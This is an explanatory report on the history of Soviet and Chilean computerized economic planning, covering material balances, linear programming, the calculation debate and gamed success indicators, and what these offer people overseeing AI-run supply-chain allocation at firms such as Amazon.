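# Lessons from cybernetic planning projects for overseeing AI-run economic coordination

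## Computerized planning then and AI-run allocation now

Computerized economic planning means using computers to work out who in an economy should produce, receive or ship what. Engineers and economists in the Soviet Union pursued it from the late 1950s to the 1980s, and a small team in Chile tried it between 1971 and 1973. None of their projects ever ran an economy. Companies now use AI for part of the same work. It predicts how much customers will buy, proposes orders, and in some firms places the orders and picks the warehouse. In this report, an "allocation system" is any such software, old or new, and its overseer is the person or body responsible for checking it, correcting it and, if necessary, stopping it. The planning projects left a long record of how allocation systems go wrong, and overseers of the new ones face some of the same problems.

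### Rolled steel, summer 1937

In a command economy the state, rather than buyers and sellers, decides what factories make and who gets the output. The CIA's *Management of the Soviet Industrial Enterprise* (1956) describes the Soviet chain of command. The eleven members of the Communist Party's Presidium set production goals for strategic goods and decided which industries had priority. Each ministry, the directorates under it and the factories then had binding plans, and the plans at each level were supposed to add up to the plan of the level above. Gosplan, the state planning committee, did the calculations.

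The ministry files examined in Markevich and Gregory's *Soviet Planning Archives* (2003) show most clearly how this worked for a single good. The files date from the 1930s, before computers, but they show the kind of procedure that later engineers set out to automate. In planning rolled steel for the third quarter of 1937, the Politburo, as the Presidium was then known, dealt in broad totals such as the gross output of heavy industry. Gosplan's specialists, who numbered about seven hundred in the mid-1930s, turned these totals into "control figures", or preliminary targets, for the ministry of heavy industry. The ministry's planning department passed the targets to Gump, its main administration for metals, which bargained with the plants. The plants cited broken furnaces and overdue repairs. Gump sometimes gave way, but it told the Petrovsky Factory to postpone a furnace repair and roll more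 sheet iron.

The quarter began on July 1. Gump sent the plants their rolled-steel plans on July 17, but received its own rolled-steel targets from the ministry only on August 8. Between those dates, the director of the Makeevsky works protested that Gump kept changing the plant's product mix in ways unrelated to the country's metal needs. On August 29, almost two months into the quarter, the Dzerzhinsky Steel Plant was still writing to Gump for its confirmed plan, including the financial part, which it needed for its quarterly report. Plants in this position worked out the missing cost and profit figures themselves and sent them up for approval. The results became a benchmark for later plans, so the plants helped set the standard by which their superiors judged them.

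The plants still made steel, working from provisional agreements with Gump. Markevich and Gregory point out that public universities also start the year without an approved budget, and that late plans do not prove an economy unplanned. They think constant revision did more damage, since the Politburo, Gosplan, the ministry and Gump could each change a target at any time. Ministries were still changing targets in 1979. Kushnirsky (1982), an economist who had built planning models for the Ukrainian branch of Gosplan, cites figures showing that 6,600 of the country's 43,000 enterprises were behind plan after eleven months of that year, but only 2,800 were by the end of December, because ministries had cut the targets in the last month.

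### Balances, tables and feedback

Gosplan's basic tool was the material balance, a table that compares the supply of one good with its planned uses. According to Linz's *Material Balances*, current output plus stocks plus imports must equal the amounts that go to industry, households and export. Suppose tire factories will make 90 tires, warehouses hold 10 and 5 come from abroad. Truck plants need 80, households 20 and foreign buyers 10. Supply is 105 and planned use is 110. In a market, the price would rise until somebody bought fewer tires. Soviet planners changed the quantities instead of the price, and they usually covered a shortage by cutting households' share.

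By Kushnirsky's count, the annual plan for 1981 used more than 2,000 of these balances, and each depended on others. Making more tires takes more steel cord, and making steel takes coal, so a correction to one balance required corrections to others.

Planners can account for all the links together with an input-output table, which lists how much of each industry's product every other industry uses per unit of output. Suppose an economy has two goods, and a ton of steel uses half a ton of coal while a ton of coal uses a tenth of a ton of steel. The planners want 100 tons of steel for final use. Making that steel takes 50 tons of coal, mining the coal uses up 5 more tons of steel, making those 5 tons takes another 2.5 tons of coal, and so on in shrinking steps. If *s* is total steel and *c* total coal, then *s* = 100 + 0.1*c* and *c* = 0.5*s*, which gives about 105.3 tons of steel and 52.6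 tons of coal. With hundreds of goods, planners need a computer to do the calculation.

Gosplan's staff never came to like the input-output model, and Kushnirsky thinks they had reasons. A material balance compares separate sources of information on supply and use, so a mistake in either can show up as a gap between them. The input-output model computes output from demand, so there is no independent output figure to check against. Soviet planners also knew less about final demand, the model's starting point, than about what factories could produce.

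Cybernetic planners aimed instead to steer the economy while it ran. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1948 definition of cybernetics as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Its central idea is control by feedback, which means measuring something, comparing it with the goal, acting on the difference and measuring again. A thermostat controls the heat of a room this way, and a shopkeeper controls stock this way by counting the tins on a shelf each evening and reordering when fewer than twenty remain. Both depend on accurate measurement, and a thermostat with a faulty thermometer will hold the room at the wrong temperature indefinitely.

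### Four projects

In October 1961, in time for a party congress, a group of Soviet mathematicians, economists and computer specialists published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, by the historian Gerovitch, recounts their proposal for computer centers across the country that would process economic data and suggest improvements. Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, wanted a military network to do this work in peacetime, but the armed forces did not want to share their computers. Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, then drew up the most ambitious version, OGAS. The table compares OGAS with the three other projects that matter most for what follows.

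| Project | Dates | Purpose | What its makers built | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS (Soviet Union) | From the early 1960s | A national computer network for managing the whole economy | Separate systems in ministries and factories | The national network never came into being as designed |
| SOFE, the "system for optimal functioning of the economy" (Soviet Union) | 1960s to 1980s | A mathematical method for finding the best plan for the country | Theory and models | Gosplan never adopted it as its way of planning |
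| ASPR, the automated planning calculations system (Soviet Union) | From the late 1960s | Computerizing Gosplan's own calculations | Programs for a first list of planning problems, with some data still processed by hand between computers | Unfinished in 1982; the state dissolved Gosplan in 1991 |
| Cybersyn (Chile) | 1971 to 1973 | Helping the government manage newly nationalized industry | A telex network, forecasting software, a prototype operations room and an early economic simulator | The military coup of September 11, 1973 |

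ASPR got furthest inside a working planning office, but its goals shrank over time. Its founders promised to replace most planning calculations with mathematical optimization. Kushnirsky quotes a later estimate by the head of the Gosplan unit in charge that 90 percent of the work for annual plans was plain data processing. Kushnirsky judged ASPR harshly, and he had a grievance against its designers. In 1973 he urged them to build a central subsystem first, but one of them dismissed his advice, and Gosplan began such a subsystem seven years later. However, ASPR's chief designer, a deputy chairman of Gosplan, admitted much the same faults, including the lack of a common database, so the harsh verdict does not rest on Kushnirsky alone.

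Cybersyn is weaker evidence either way. Medina describes how its telex network helped the Allende government move fuel and raw materials during a truck owners' strike in October 1972, but the coup came before anyone could learn whether the full system would have managed Chilean industry well.

### How much AI systems decide in late 2026

Software can hold three levels of authority over a supply chain, and sales material tends to blur them. A forecasting system predicts demand, and people decide what to do about it. A recommending system proposes an action, such as ordering 400 units, for a person to approve. An autonomous system places the order without approval.

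Amazon has gone a long way toward the last of these. Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system* distinguishes the company's forecasting models from its buying systems, which set how much to purchase from each supplier, and its placement systems, which choose the warehouse. All of them belong to the Supply Chain Optimization Technologies (SCOT) team. In June 2025 (Fortune, 2025), Amazon unveiled a new forecasting model, which it described as predicting what customers want, where and when. Other Amazon software turns forecasts into purchases.

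Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* describes how the company reached that point in stages. In the early 2010s, the team ran randomized trials lasting several months, beginning with media products. Staff managed some items in the traditional way while algorithms bought and placed the others. People could override the algorithms but seldom did. Around 2014, somebody at a senior meeting proposed making whole categories "100% automated". Somebody else answered that all hell would break loose, but the company went ahead. In-stock rates rose and costs fell, by Amazon's account, and the automation spread through the retail business. In April 2026, Abhishek Gupta, a SCOT director, told Supply Chain Dive that the system decides what to buy, where to put it and how to ship it.

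This is Amazon's account of its own success, which is a reason to read it with caution. It gives no tally of bad purchases, and it describes human overrides only for the early trials, so it is unclear what staff can stop today. A SCOT vice president says that when a seller asks why its stock levels have changed, finding the answer can take hundreds of hours of staff time, a difficulty any overseer would recognize. SCOT's record also cannot simply be credited to current AI agents, which are built on language models and can hold a conversation or operate other software. SCOT is much older and grew out of statistical forecasting and mathematical optimization.

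Amazon sells a more cautious system to outside customers. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched a set of planning agents in April 2026, after trials with more than ten companies. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Decisions*, the agents sort through thousands of alerts and propose responses, such as purchase orders and transfers of stock between sites. AWS tells customers "You review and approve", and the agents enter an action in the customer's other systems only after that approval. The product page also advertises agents that generate supply plans, a function that AWS's documentation labels "preview", meaning that customers can try it before general release.

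At the logistics company DHL, the word "autonomous" has a narrower meaning. DHL (2025) announced that its contract logistics division was using agents from a startup, HappyRobot, to handle phone calls and emails without a person on the line. The agents schedule appointments, call drivers to follow up on deliveries and coordinate urgent warehouse matters. An agent that books a loading slot does allocate a resource, since no other truck can use that slot. But DHL does not say that the agents decide what anyone orders or where stock goes. In the same announcement, HappyRobot's chief executive describes a broader vision of AI workers "actively managing workflows" across global supply chains.

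Amazon is probably not typical. Gieger and Metzger (2026) write in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, a World Economic Forum article, that most supply chains still run on disconnected systems and need people to interpret the software's output and act on it. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells software that connects such systems, so SAP has a strong reason to name disconnection as the obstacle. But it has little reason to understate how far autonomy has come, which makes the admission that people are still needed more believable than the article's forecasts of savings. The article leaves each company to decide when agents may act alone, when a person must approve and when a decision should go higher up.

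### A firm is not an economy

In *Planned Economies* (2021), Shalizi distinguishes planning a whole economy, as Gosplan did, from the planning that every firm, including Amazon, does inside one. A firm already has a goal, profit, whereas a country's planners must first settle through politics what the plan is for. Planning a country is also harder because of its size, since in every formal version of the planning problem that Shalizi knows, the difficulty grows faster than the number of things to plan. Success inside one company is therefore poor evidence that the same methods would scale to a nation. Nor is the Soviet failure good evidence that a retailer cannot automate its purchasing.

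The two cases also differ in speed. Gump's rolled-steel targets arrived more than five weeks into the quarter, while Amazon's systems track over a billion inventory updates a day. Overseers of AI will seldom have to deal with late plans. They have more reason to worry that a wrong order will go out before anyone has looked at it or, as Gieger and Metzger warn, that many firms with similar data and software will all turn to the same suppliers at once.

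Three causes of failure carry over to AI-run allocation, and all of them were already present when Soviet planners drew up material balances on paper: false data, institutional resistance and misspecification. Linz notes that Soviet managers could earn bonuses of up to 60 percent of their monthly wage for meeting targets, so they understated what their plants could make and ordered more inputs than they needed. Some also reported output that did not exist, a practice known as *pripiski*, or padding. Institutional resistance came from the ministries, which Markevich and Gregory found withholding the plans of individual factories from Gosplan, at times in the name of national security, to keep their freedom to move resources around. Misspecification is a mismatch between a model's structure, data or goal and the economy it is meant to describe. Gosplan's balance for rolled metal, for example,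 added together products that could not replace one another, so the totals could agree on paper while a plant that needed rails received sheet.

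## Finding out what limits the system: computing power, knowledge or incentives

Suppose a retailer's software keeps sending too few heaters to one town. It may not have had enough computing time to work out a better plan. It may have lacked information, such as the closure of a rival shop. Or the store's manager may have overstated the stock on the shelves to hide losses. Faster computers would fix only the first problem. The second requires better information, and the third requires changing what the manager stands to gain or lose by reporting honestly.

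Economists give three explanations for why computerized planning disappointed: the computers were too weak, the planners could not know enough, or the people who supplied the figures had reasons to distort them. All three can be true at once, but they predict different results. If computing power was the limit, plans should have improved as computers did, whereas faster computers would not have made plans better if the problem was missing knowledge or dishonest figures.

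### A plan for coats and blankets

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich wrote a manuscript on planning in 1939 that appeared in print only twenty years later, according to *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning* (Andreff, 2026). His method, linear programming, finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all linear, meaning that making twice as much of a product is worth twice as much and uses twice the resources.

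Suppose a factory has 120 meters of cloth and 80 machine hours. A coat takes 2 meters and 2 hours, and a blanket takes 3 meters and 1 hour. The planners value a coat at 6 points and a blanket at 5. If *c* is the number of coats and *b* the number of blankets, they want to make 6*c* + 5*b* as large as possible while

2*c* + 3*b* ≤ 120 (cloth)

2*c* + *b* ≤ 80 (machine hours)

A linear problem always has a best plan at a corner, a point where limits meet. This factory's problem has four corners. Making nothing is worth 0, making 40 blankets is worth 200, and making 40 coats is worth 240. The best plan is at the fourth corner, where making 30 coats and 20 blankets uses up all the cloth and machine hours and is worth 280.

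If the factory gets one more meter of cloth, the best plan becomes 29.75 coats and 20.5 blankets, worth 281 points, so the extra meter adds 1 point. An extra machine hour adds 2. These gains are the shadow prices of cloth and machine time. A manager can use them to judge a new product without seeing the whole plan. A scarf that needs 1 meter and half an hour uses resources worth 2 points elsewhere, so the factory should make it only if the planners value it at more than 2. Shadow prices hold only within a range. Once the factory has 240 meters of cloth, more cloth adds nothing, because machine time is then the only limit.

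The planners had to supply the 6 and the 5 themselves, a choice discussed in the next section, and the factory had to supply the rest.

### A thousand years for one plan

Could a computer do this for a whole country? Cockshott, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, cites a Soviet economist's estimate that the population of the entire world would need millions of years to solve the equations for a plan of Ukraine alone. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, put the complaint on a firmer footing. For a problem with *n* variables and *m* limits, the best guarantee then available put the number of arithmetic steps in proportion to

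(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

where *ε* is the error that the planners will accept. If the limits multiply along with the variables, the steps grow roughly as *n*^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

In 2012 a good commercial program could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. That is about one variable for each of the 12 million distinct products that the economist Alec Nove estimated the Soviet Union had in 1983. A plan must also account for transport, or goods end up in the wrong places, so the same coat in Smolensk and in Moscow needs two variables. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables. Even if the 12-million-variable problem took only one second, as Shalizi generously assumed, one plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Computing only the shadow prices and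 letting factories trade at them would not help, because no known method finds the prices faster than the plan.

The thousand years comes almost entirely from the exponent, 3.5. That figure is an upper bound for every linear program, and Shalizi used it to estimate the running time of ordinary ones. The table also starts from one second for the smaller problem, and shows how long the larger one would take if the number of steps grew more slowly.

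| Steps grow as | Time for 12 billion variables |
|---|---|
| *n*^3.5 | about 1,000 years |
| *n*³ | about 32 years |
| *n*² | about 12 days |
| *n* | about 17 minutes |

No planning office ever had a problem of this size to run, so nobody knows which row would apply.

### Rough plans, empty tables and faster machines

Settling for a rough plan would save little computing time, because Shalizi's formula already allows for error. Accepting an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million halves log(1/*ε*), so a computation that would have taken a thousand years would still take five hundred. Planners can save more only by giving up any guarantee of how close they are to the best plan.

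From 1963 to 1968, the economist János Kornai worked with Hungarian planners on a central program linked to 18 programs for separate sectors. The center allocated resources, the sectors sent back recommendations, and the cycle repeated until the two sides agreed. According to Andreff, the computers of the day took so long to complete this process that the planners fell back on crude approximations. Computing power was therefore a limit in this case, but it may not have been the only one. Kornai felt that mathematical planning remained alien to the planning office, and it is unclear whether officials used the results.

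Soviet planners' ordinary calculations were much smaller. Andreff reports that the most detailed input-output table they used had 110 industries. Solving a table of that size takes about 440,000 multiplications, which a computer doing a few thousand a second can finish in a few minutes. Somebody also has to collect the 12,100 figures needed to fill in the table.

Cockshott's reply to the objection about size, written around 1990, is that almost every cell in a real table is zero, so a program can skip it. A table for a million products has a million million cells, but a typical product has perhaps a hundred direct inputs. Cockshott's program begins by dividing the available stocks among industries at random. It finds the input that limits each industry's output and moves whatever the industry cannot use into a common reserve. It then compares output with the targets, counting shortfalls heavily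 and surpluses hardly at all, and shifts resources from industries that are ahead to industries that are behind. On a computer that performed fewer than a million operations a second, the program balanced 3,705 invented industries in a little over 320 seconds, and the time rose roughly in proportion to the number of industries. Cockshott concluded that a supercomputer could balance a whole economy in about the same time.

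Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott's program only calculates the inputs for a plan that somebody has already made. Anyone who knows that the factory will make 30 coats and 20 blankets can quickly work out the cloth and hours needed, but linear programming has to find those quantities. This is a little unfair, because Cockshott's program also shares out scarce stocks when the targets are out of reach. Still, it takes the targets as given and allows only one way of making each product, so it leaves out much of what makes planning hard.

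Newer work on better machines leaves the same gap. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) found it "trivial" to plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware, with a new plan every night. But its program also works backward from a given list of demands, and Shalizi's problem has more than 200,000 times as many variables.

Fixed costs are a worse obstacle than size. Suppose the factory must spend 50 points to set up its blanket line. The mixed plan is then worth 230, less than the 240 from making 40 coats alone. The planners have to solve the problem twice to find this out, once with the line open and once with it closed. Fifty such lines give about a million billion combinations. Good software can often rule out most of them, but no general method is guaranteed to. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that a standard puzzle built from yes-or-no choices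 takes fewer steps than theorists had assumed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new bound, which still grows almost exponentially, so it doesn't make large plans practical to compute. Shalizi adds that fixed costs also undermine the proofs that markets find the best outcome.

### The algorithm of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one of several results from that day listed in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026). An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Linear programming has had polynomial algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains that their guarantees depended on the number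 of variables, the number of limits and the number of digits in the data. If the planners valued a coat at 6.0001 points instead of 6, the guarantee allowed for more steps, even though the factory had not changed.

The maximum number of arithmetic steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on how many digits the input numbers have. Such an algorithm settles one of the main open questions in optimization theory.

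It barely changes Shalizi's estimate, which was large because of the number of variables. Precision was never the main difficulty in planning, where few figures are accurate to more than three or four digits. "Polynomial" is also a loose standard. It covers both *n*² and *n*^20, and an algorithm that needed *n*^20 steps would be useless for a plan with a hundred products. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) traces this looseness to 1965, when Jack Edmonds chose the word "good" for algorithms that are faster than checking every possibility.

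Software can also run far faster than theory guarantees. In *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts (2026) points out that the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of possible plans, is much faster than theory can explain. Another OpenAI proof of November 24 established that some shapes have corners too far apart for any such walk between them to take a polynomial number of steps. But Huiberts reports that the smallest shape in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, which would correspond to a plan with that many products.

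An overseer will therefore learn more by timing the software than from theoretical results. The overseer can run the company's own problem at a tenth, half and full size and measure how the computing time grows. The overseer can then give the software ten times its usual computing time on the same data. If the plan hardly improves, computing power is probably not the limit.

### The calculation debate

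Economists were debating whether planning could work before they had computers to test it. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), which centers on a simulated contest between a planner and a market, summarizes the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises's argument. To choose between two ways of making something, planners must compare unlike things, such as cloth and machine time, in a common unit. Mises held that market prices supply that unit, and that machines and materials have such prices only where private owners trade them. Common ownership ends this trade, he argued, so planners cannot tell an economical plan from a wasteful one.

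The coat factory is a counterexample to the claim that only trade can supply the unit. Nobody there bought or sold anything, yet cloth came out at 1 point and a machine hour at 2. Better computers extend the counterexample to larger problems, but they do not supply the values and technical figures it starts from. No one has turned Mises's argument about planning into a formal proof. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) put Mises's general theory of human action into symbolic logic and checked by computer that the axioms are consistent, but left money, ownership and the planner's problem for later work.

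Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, agreed in 1936 that planners need prices but thought that they could find them by trial and error. In Lange's main scheme, people choose their own jobs and purchases, and a central board sets prices only for the goods that factories buy from one another. Managers decide what to buy and make at those prices. The board then raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud later wrote down a similar rule for consumer goods:

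percentage change in price = *a* × percentage gap between demand and supply

With *a* set at 0.5, demand 20 percent above supply raises the price by 10 percent.

Lange needed prices to settle before conditions changed, and computers help a great deal with this. Software can respond to a new price in seconds, whereas Soviet enterprises had to fill in long questionnaires. But speed does not guarantee that prices will settle. Andreff recalls that Sonnenschein, Debreu and Mantel proved in 1973 and 1974 that they may not, unless demand behaves in special ways. Lange also needed managers to answer honestly, and Malinvaud worried that enterprises could report whatever figures suited them.

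Friedrich Hayek shifted the argument from arithmetic to knowledge. He wrote that an economy has to use "knowledge which is not given to anyone in its totality" (quoted in *Computational foundations of the human world*, 2026). Much of this knowledge is local, some of it is hard to put into words, and it changes while planners are collecting it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses that Hayek was describing a limit on what any planner can know, which is a stronger objection than inefficiency. In the coat factory, suppose a mild winter cuts the value of a coat from 6 points to 3. The best plan is now 40 blankets and no coats, but nothing in the factory's own records changes until coats stop selling. Shalizi thinks Hayek was right about the need for this kind of feedback, but adds that unsold stock can provide it as well as prices can.

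AI weakens part of Hayek's case. Scanners and sensors bring local facts to a center quickly, as Amazon's inventory systems already do inside one firm, and a forecasting model can detect shopping habits that no shopper could describe. Samothrakis argues that needs such as food, shelter and electricity are similar from person to person and change slowly, so ordinary machine learning can predict them, but calls the knowledge objection "still very valid" in general. Past sales and output are a poor guide to how a new product would sell or what a factory could do with a different machine, so somebody has to try these things to find out.

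Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell replied to both Austrians that computers could plan directly in physical units and hours of labor, using data from an automatic network. Their case has grown stronger as computing has become cheaper and data easier to collect. But it still assumes a planning authority that knows what it wants, controls the means of production and receives accurate figures. Cockshott concedes that the results would be only "as valid as the data available".

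### When the figures became real

Suppose the director of the coat factory tells the planners that a coat takes 2.5 machine hours instead of 2. The best plan in whole numbers is now 22 coats and 25 blankets, and a computer a million times faster would return the same one. The plan is worth 257 points instead of 280, and the director has 11 spare machine hours that the planners don't know about.

One Soviet trial came close to isolating incentives as the limit. Andreff writes that 42 ministries and main administrations had connected their computers to Gosplan's planning system, ASPR, by 1972. Gosplan tested the SOFE models by asking ministries and enterprises for fictitious figures about their plans, and the test went well. When it then asked for true figures for the 1976 to 1990 long-term plan, they refused. Andreff's explanation is that whoever hands over information also hands over power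 to decide.

The trial is weaker evidence than it looks, because Andreff cites no source for it and the made-up figures may have posed an easier problem in other ways. But its result fits what Markevich and Gregory found in files from the 1930s. Ministries were already hiding factories' plans from Gosplan then, and computers could not have been the cause.

Economists have designed payment rules, known as Groves mechanisms, that give participants an incentive to report honestly by charging each one for the effect of its report on everybody else. Shalizi's view that there is no good mathematical answer to people who lie to planners is therefore slightly too strong. But Fernández Salguero notes that these rules work only under particular assumptions about what the participants want.

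An overseer can deliberately repeat the Soviet comparison by asking for the same kind of figure when nothing depends on it and again when it will set a budget or a target. Honest mistakes are usually a mix of too high and too low, while self-interest pushes the figures in one direction. Once the true figures are known, the overseer can also rerun the old plan with them and compare the results. In the coat factory, the false report made the result 23 points worse. A company has an advantage over Gosplan because it can often count its own stock, whereas Gosplan had to rely on the ministries' reports.

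### What each project can test

The Soviet state never built OGAS as designed, so the project can't show whether a national computer network would have improved planning. It is evidence about whether Soviet institutions would share their computers and data. SOFE left mostly theory and models, so apart from the trial with fictitious figures, it is evidence of the same kind. Part of ASPR did run, and a later section looks at how well its models fitted the economy. The Hungarian work tested computing power, but only that of the 1960s.

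Cybersyn's telex network proved useful during the truck owners' strike, before the coup ended the project. This is evidence that fast messages help in an emergency, but not much evidence about the forecasting software or the operations room. Fernández Salguero values the project as a design for feedback and human decision-making, not as proof that anyone could optimize a national economy. In 2012, Shalizi declined to give an opinion when asked about Chile.

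The historical record is biased toward evidence about incentives, because opponents stopped or shrank most of the projects before their calculations mattered much. It contains little evidence about how a finished system would have coped with the limits of computing and knowledge, so it does not show that incentives are the largest problem in general. Companies can get the missing evidence much more easily. In its early trials, Amazon let algorithms buy some products while staff bought others, a comparison that no government ever made with a national plan.

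## Setting goals and rewards that do not invite gaming

The coat factory's planners valued a coat at 6 points and a blanket at 5, and the whole plan followed from those two numbers. Somebody has to choose such numbers for every allocation system. The system needs a goal, and the managers and AI agents inside it need success indicators, the measured quantities that decide a manager's bonus or an agent's score. A wrong goal produces the wrong plan even when people are honest and the computers are accurate, and a wrong indicator rewards people for doing something nobody wanted.

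### Three goals for one country

SOFE, the Soviet research program for finding the best plan for the country, needed an explicit goal more than any other planning project. It was based at the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute, which opened in Moscow in 1963 under the economist Nikolai Fedorenko. According to *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (Ericson 2018), the program's economists recommended that planners set a few targets and keep them stable. Enterprises would bid for orders from the plan, sign contracts with one another and sell any extra output at negotiated prices. Shadow prices would guide their decisions, and a national computer network would gather the data.

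Optimal planning required a goal function, a formula that scores every possible plan so that a computer can pick the best one. SOFE's economists proposed at least three kinds. Kantorovich and Aron Katsenelinboigen let politicians set the targets or the mix of goods, then used mathematics to find the largest output or the lowest cost. Nemchinov, an older economist whose ideas SOFE adopted, preferred a goal based on "rational, scientifically based norms", which in practice would mean expert judgment. Volkonskii wanted to start from what users demanded.

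These goals can lead to very different plans. Suppose the coat factory still has 120 meters of cloth and 80 machine hours. Politicians want one blanket with every coat. Experts rate a coat at 6 points and a blanket at 2. Buyers will pay 3 rubles for a coat and 5 for a blanket.

| Who sets the goal | Best plan | Gain from one more meter of cloth | Gain from one more machine hour |
|---|---|---|---|
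| Politicians | 24 coats and 24 blankets | A fifth of a coat-and-blanket set | Nothing |
| Experts | 40 coats | Nothing | 3 points |
| Buyers | 40 blankets | About 1.67 rubles | Nothing |

No calculation can show which plan is right. Shadow prices can't either, because they depend on the goal. For example, extra cloth has no value if the experts choose the goal, but it is the only thing worth having more of if the buyers choose it.

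*Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (Katsenelinboigen, 1986) describes a model by the economist Novozhilov that took the quantities of final goods as given and minimized the total labor needed to make them. Its prices looked like amounts of labor, which suited Marxist doctrine. Planners still had to decide how many hours of unskilled work equaled an hour of an engineer's time, and somebody outside the model had to decide how many coats the country needed.

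Katsenelinboigen, who worked on mathematical planning for fifteen years, thought that Soviet leaders liked it because they expected it to improve the economy without reducing their power. An agreed goal function would probably have reduced it, because they would have had to state how many coats a tank was worth, and anyone with the formula could then have checked their decisions against it. Gosplan rejected SOFE's optimal plans as forecasts at best, since it considered a plan to be an order.

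The program declined slowly. Gosplan set up a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s and reduced it to part of another department about ten years later. Katsenelinboigen counted the articles on mathematical economics in a special section of a leading planning journal and found ten in 1972, eight in 1977 and two in 1979, after which the section disappeared. Some of SOFE's ideas reached the economy as experiments. According to Ericson, they gave the expected results under "hothouse" conditions but disrupted the planned economy around them, and administrators shut them down. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the late 1980s revived many of the ideas shortly before the Soviet state collapsed.

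Ericson (2019), in *The Growth and Marcescence of the "System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy"*, concludes that SOFE was inherently incapable of producing workable reforms because the task was so hard and its recommendations met political opposition. SOFE's lack of a goal function is a more general problem than that opposition, since even a government that wanted SOFE would have needed one.

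### Letting purchases set the goal

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which no human takes part in production or management. Its goal is close to Volkonskii's. The system should make

*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + *p*₃*x*₃ + …

as large as possible, where each *x* is the amount of a good that reaches consumers and each *p* is the price at which they buy exactly that amount. People vote on what the economy makes by buying it.

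McAllester uses a theorem that goes back to Kantorovich to show that such an economy does not need a single central planner. Goods that consumers never buy, such as car engines, get shadow prices. A plan is the best possible if, at the consumer and shadow prices, every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. The original coat factory's plan meets this test. With cloth at 1 point and a machine hour at 2, the resources used are worth 6 points for a coat and 5 for a blanket, the same as the finished goods. Separate agents seeking profit at these prices would have no reason to change the plan.

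The first weakness of the goal is that it treats purchases as votes, which gives rich people more votes than poor people, although poor people's needs are more pressing. Sick people may also need things that others do not. McAllester suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, and then sets fairness aside. In a fully automated economy, however, nobody earns a wage, so somebody has to decide how much money each person gets to spend, which again raises the political question that SOFE could not settle.

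Prices also change as output changes, so the system must keep measuring them. The test compares a plan only with slightly different plans, so it can miss a much better one, especially one that would sell consumers a good they have never been offered, because the consumer price of such goods is zero in McAllester's model.

McAllester asks whether an automated system could find weaknesses in the goal as the economy evolves, but does not work through a case. Suppose a bakery can sell 100 loaves at $2 each, for $200, or 60 loaves at $4 each, for $240. A system that maximized price times quantity would bake only 60. McAllester's test avoids this by holding prices fixed while evaluating a small change, so one more loaf counts as a gain at any price above zero. A company that trained its software to maximize total sales value would lose that protection. The two goals look almost the same when written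 down, so an overseer should find out which one the software has.

### From gross output to sales

In theory, a factory that pursues profit also serves the national goal if prices are right. Katsenelinboigen considered this link between the goal of the whole economy and the goals of its parts the main theoretical achievement of the later work on optimal planning. Soviet prices did not come from any optimal plan, so pursuing profit could lead a factory away from the national goal, and ministries judged factories by other success indicators.

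Until 1965 the main Soviet plan target was gross output, the value of everything a factory had worked on, including unfinished goods, so a factory could fulfill its plan with half-built machines. According to Kushnirsky, managers also understated their unfinished goods when they drew up the plan and overstated them when they reported the results, which lowered the target and raised the reported output.

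In October 1965 the Soviet government made sales the main indicator, counting only goods that purchasers had accepted. This was a sensible response to the half-built machines, but it depended on purchasers being able to refuse goods. Soviet factories could rarely change suppliers, so they accepted almost any terms to avoid angering the ones they had.

Sales targets also rewarded waste. If a plant did 100 rubles' worth of work on a machine containing 50 rubles' worth of steel, the machine would sell for 150 rubles. With 150 rubles' worth of steel, it would sell for 250 and bring the plant much closer to its target for the same work. Kushnirsky found that managers favored goods that used a lot of material, energy and bought-in parts. When power companies were in danger of missing their sales plans at the end of the year, they pressed factories to take more electricity. The government dropped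 the sales indicator for electricity and gas in 1974 and 1975.

Planners responded with more indicators. They restored binding targets for labor productivity in 1973 and added a target for the share of high-quality products in 1976. Another rule stopped factories from covering a shortfall in one product with a surplus in another. If a plant with a sales plan of 100 delivered 10 too much pipe and 15 too little rail, its actual sales were 95, but Gosplan counted 85. The rule cut bonus funds by 128 million rubles in 1979 but had little effect on deliveries. Plans changed so often that officials had trouble telling which factories had broken a contract.

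In 1979 the government replaced sales with labor productivity as the main indicator. Productivity was now measured by net output, which leaves out the cost of materials. Kushnirsky predicted that factories would start favoring goods that used a lot of labor instead of goods that used a lot of steel. He also counted five indicators that now affected the bonus, so a manager who did badly on one could make up for it on another.

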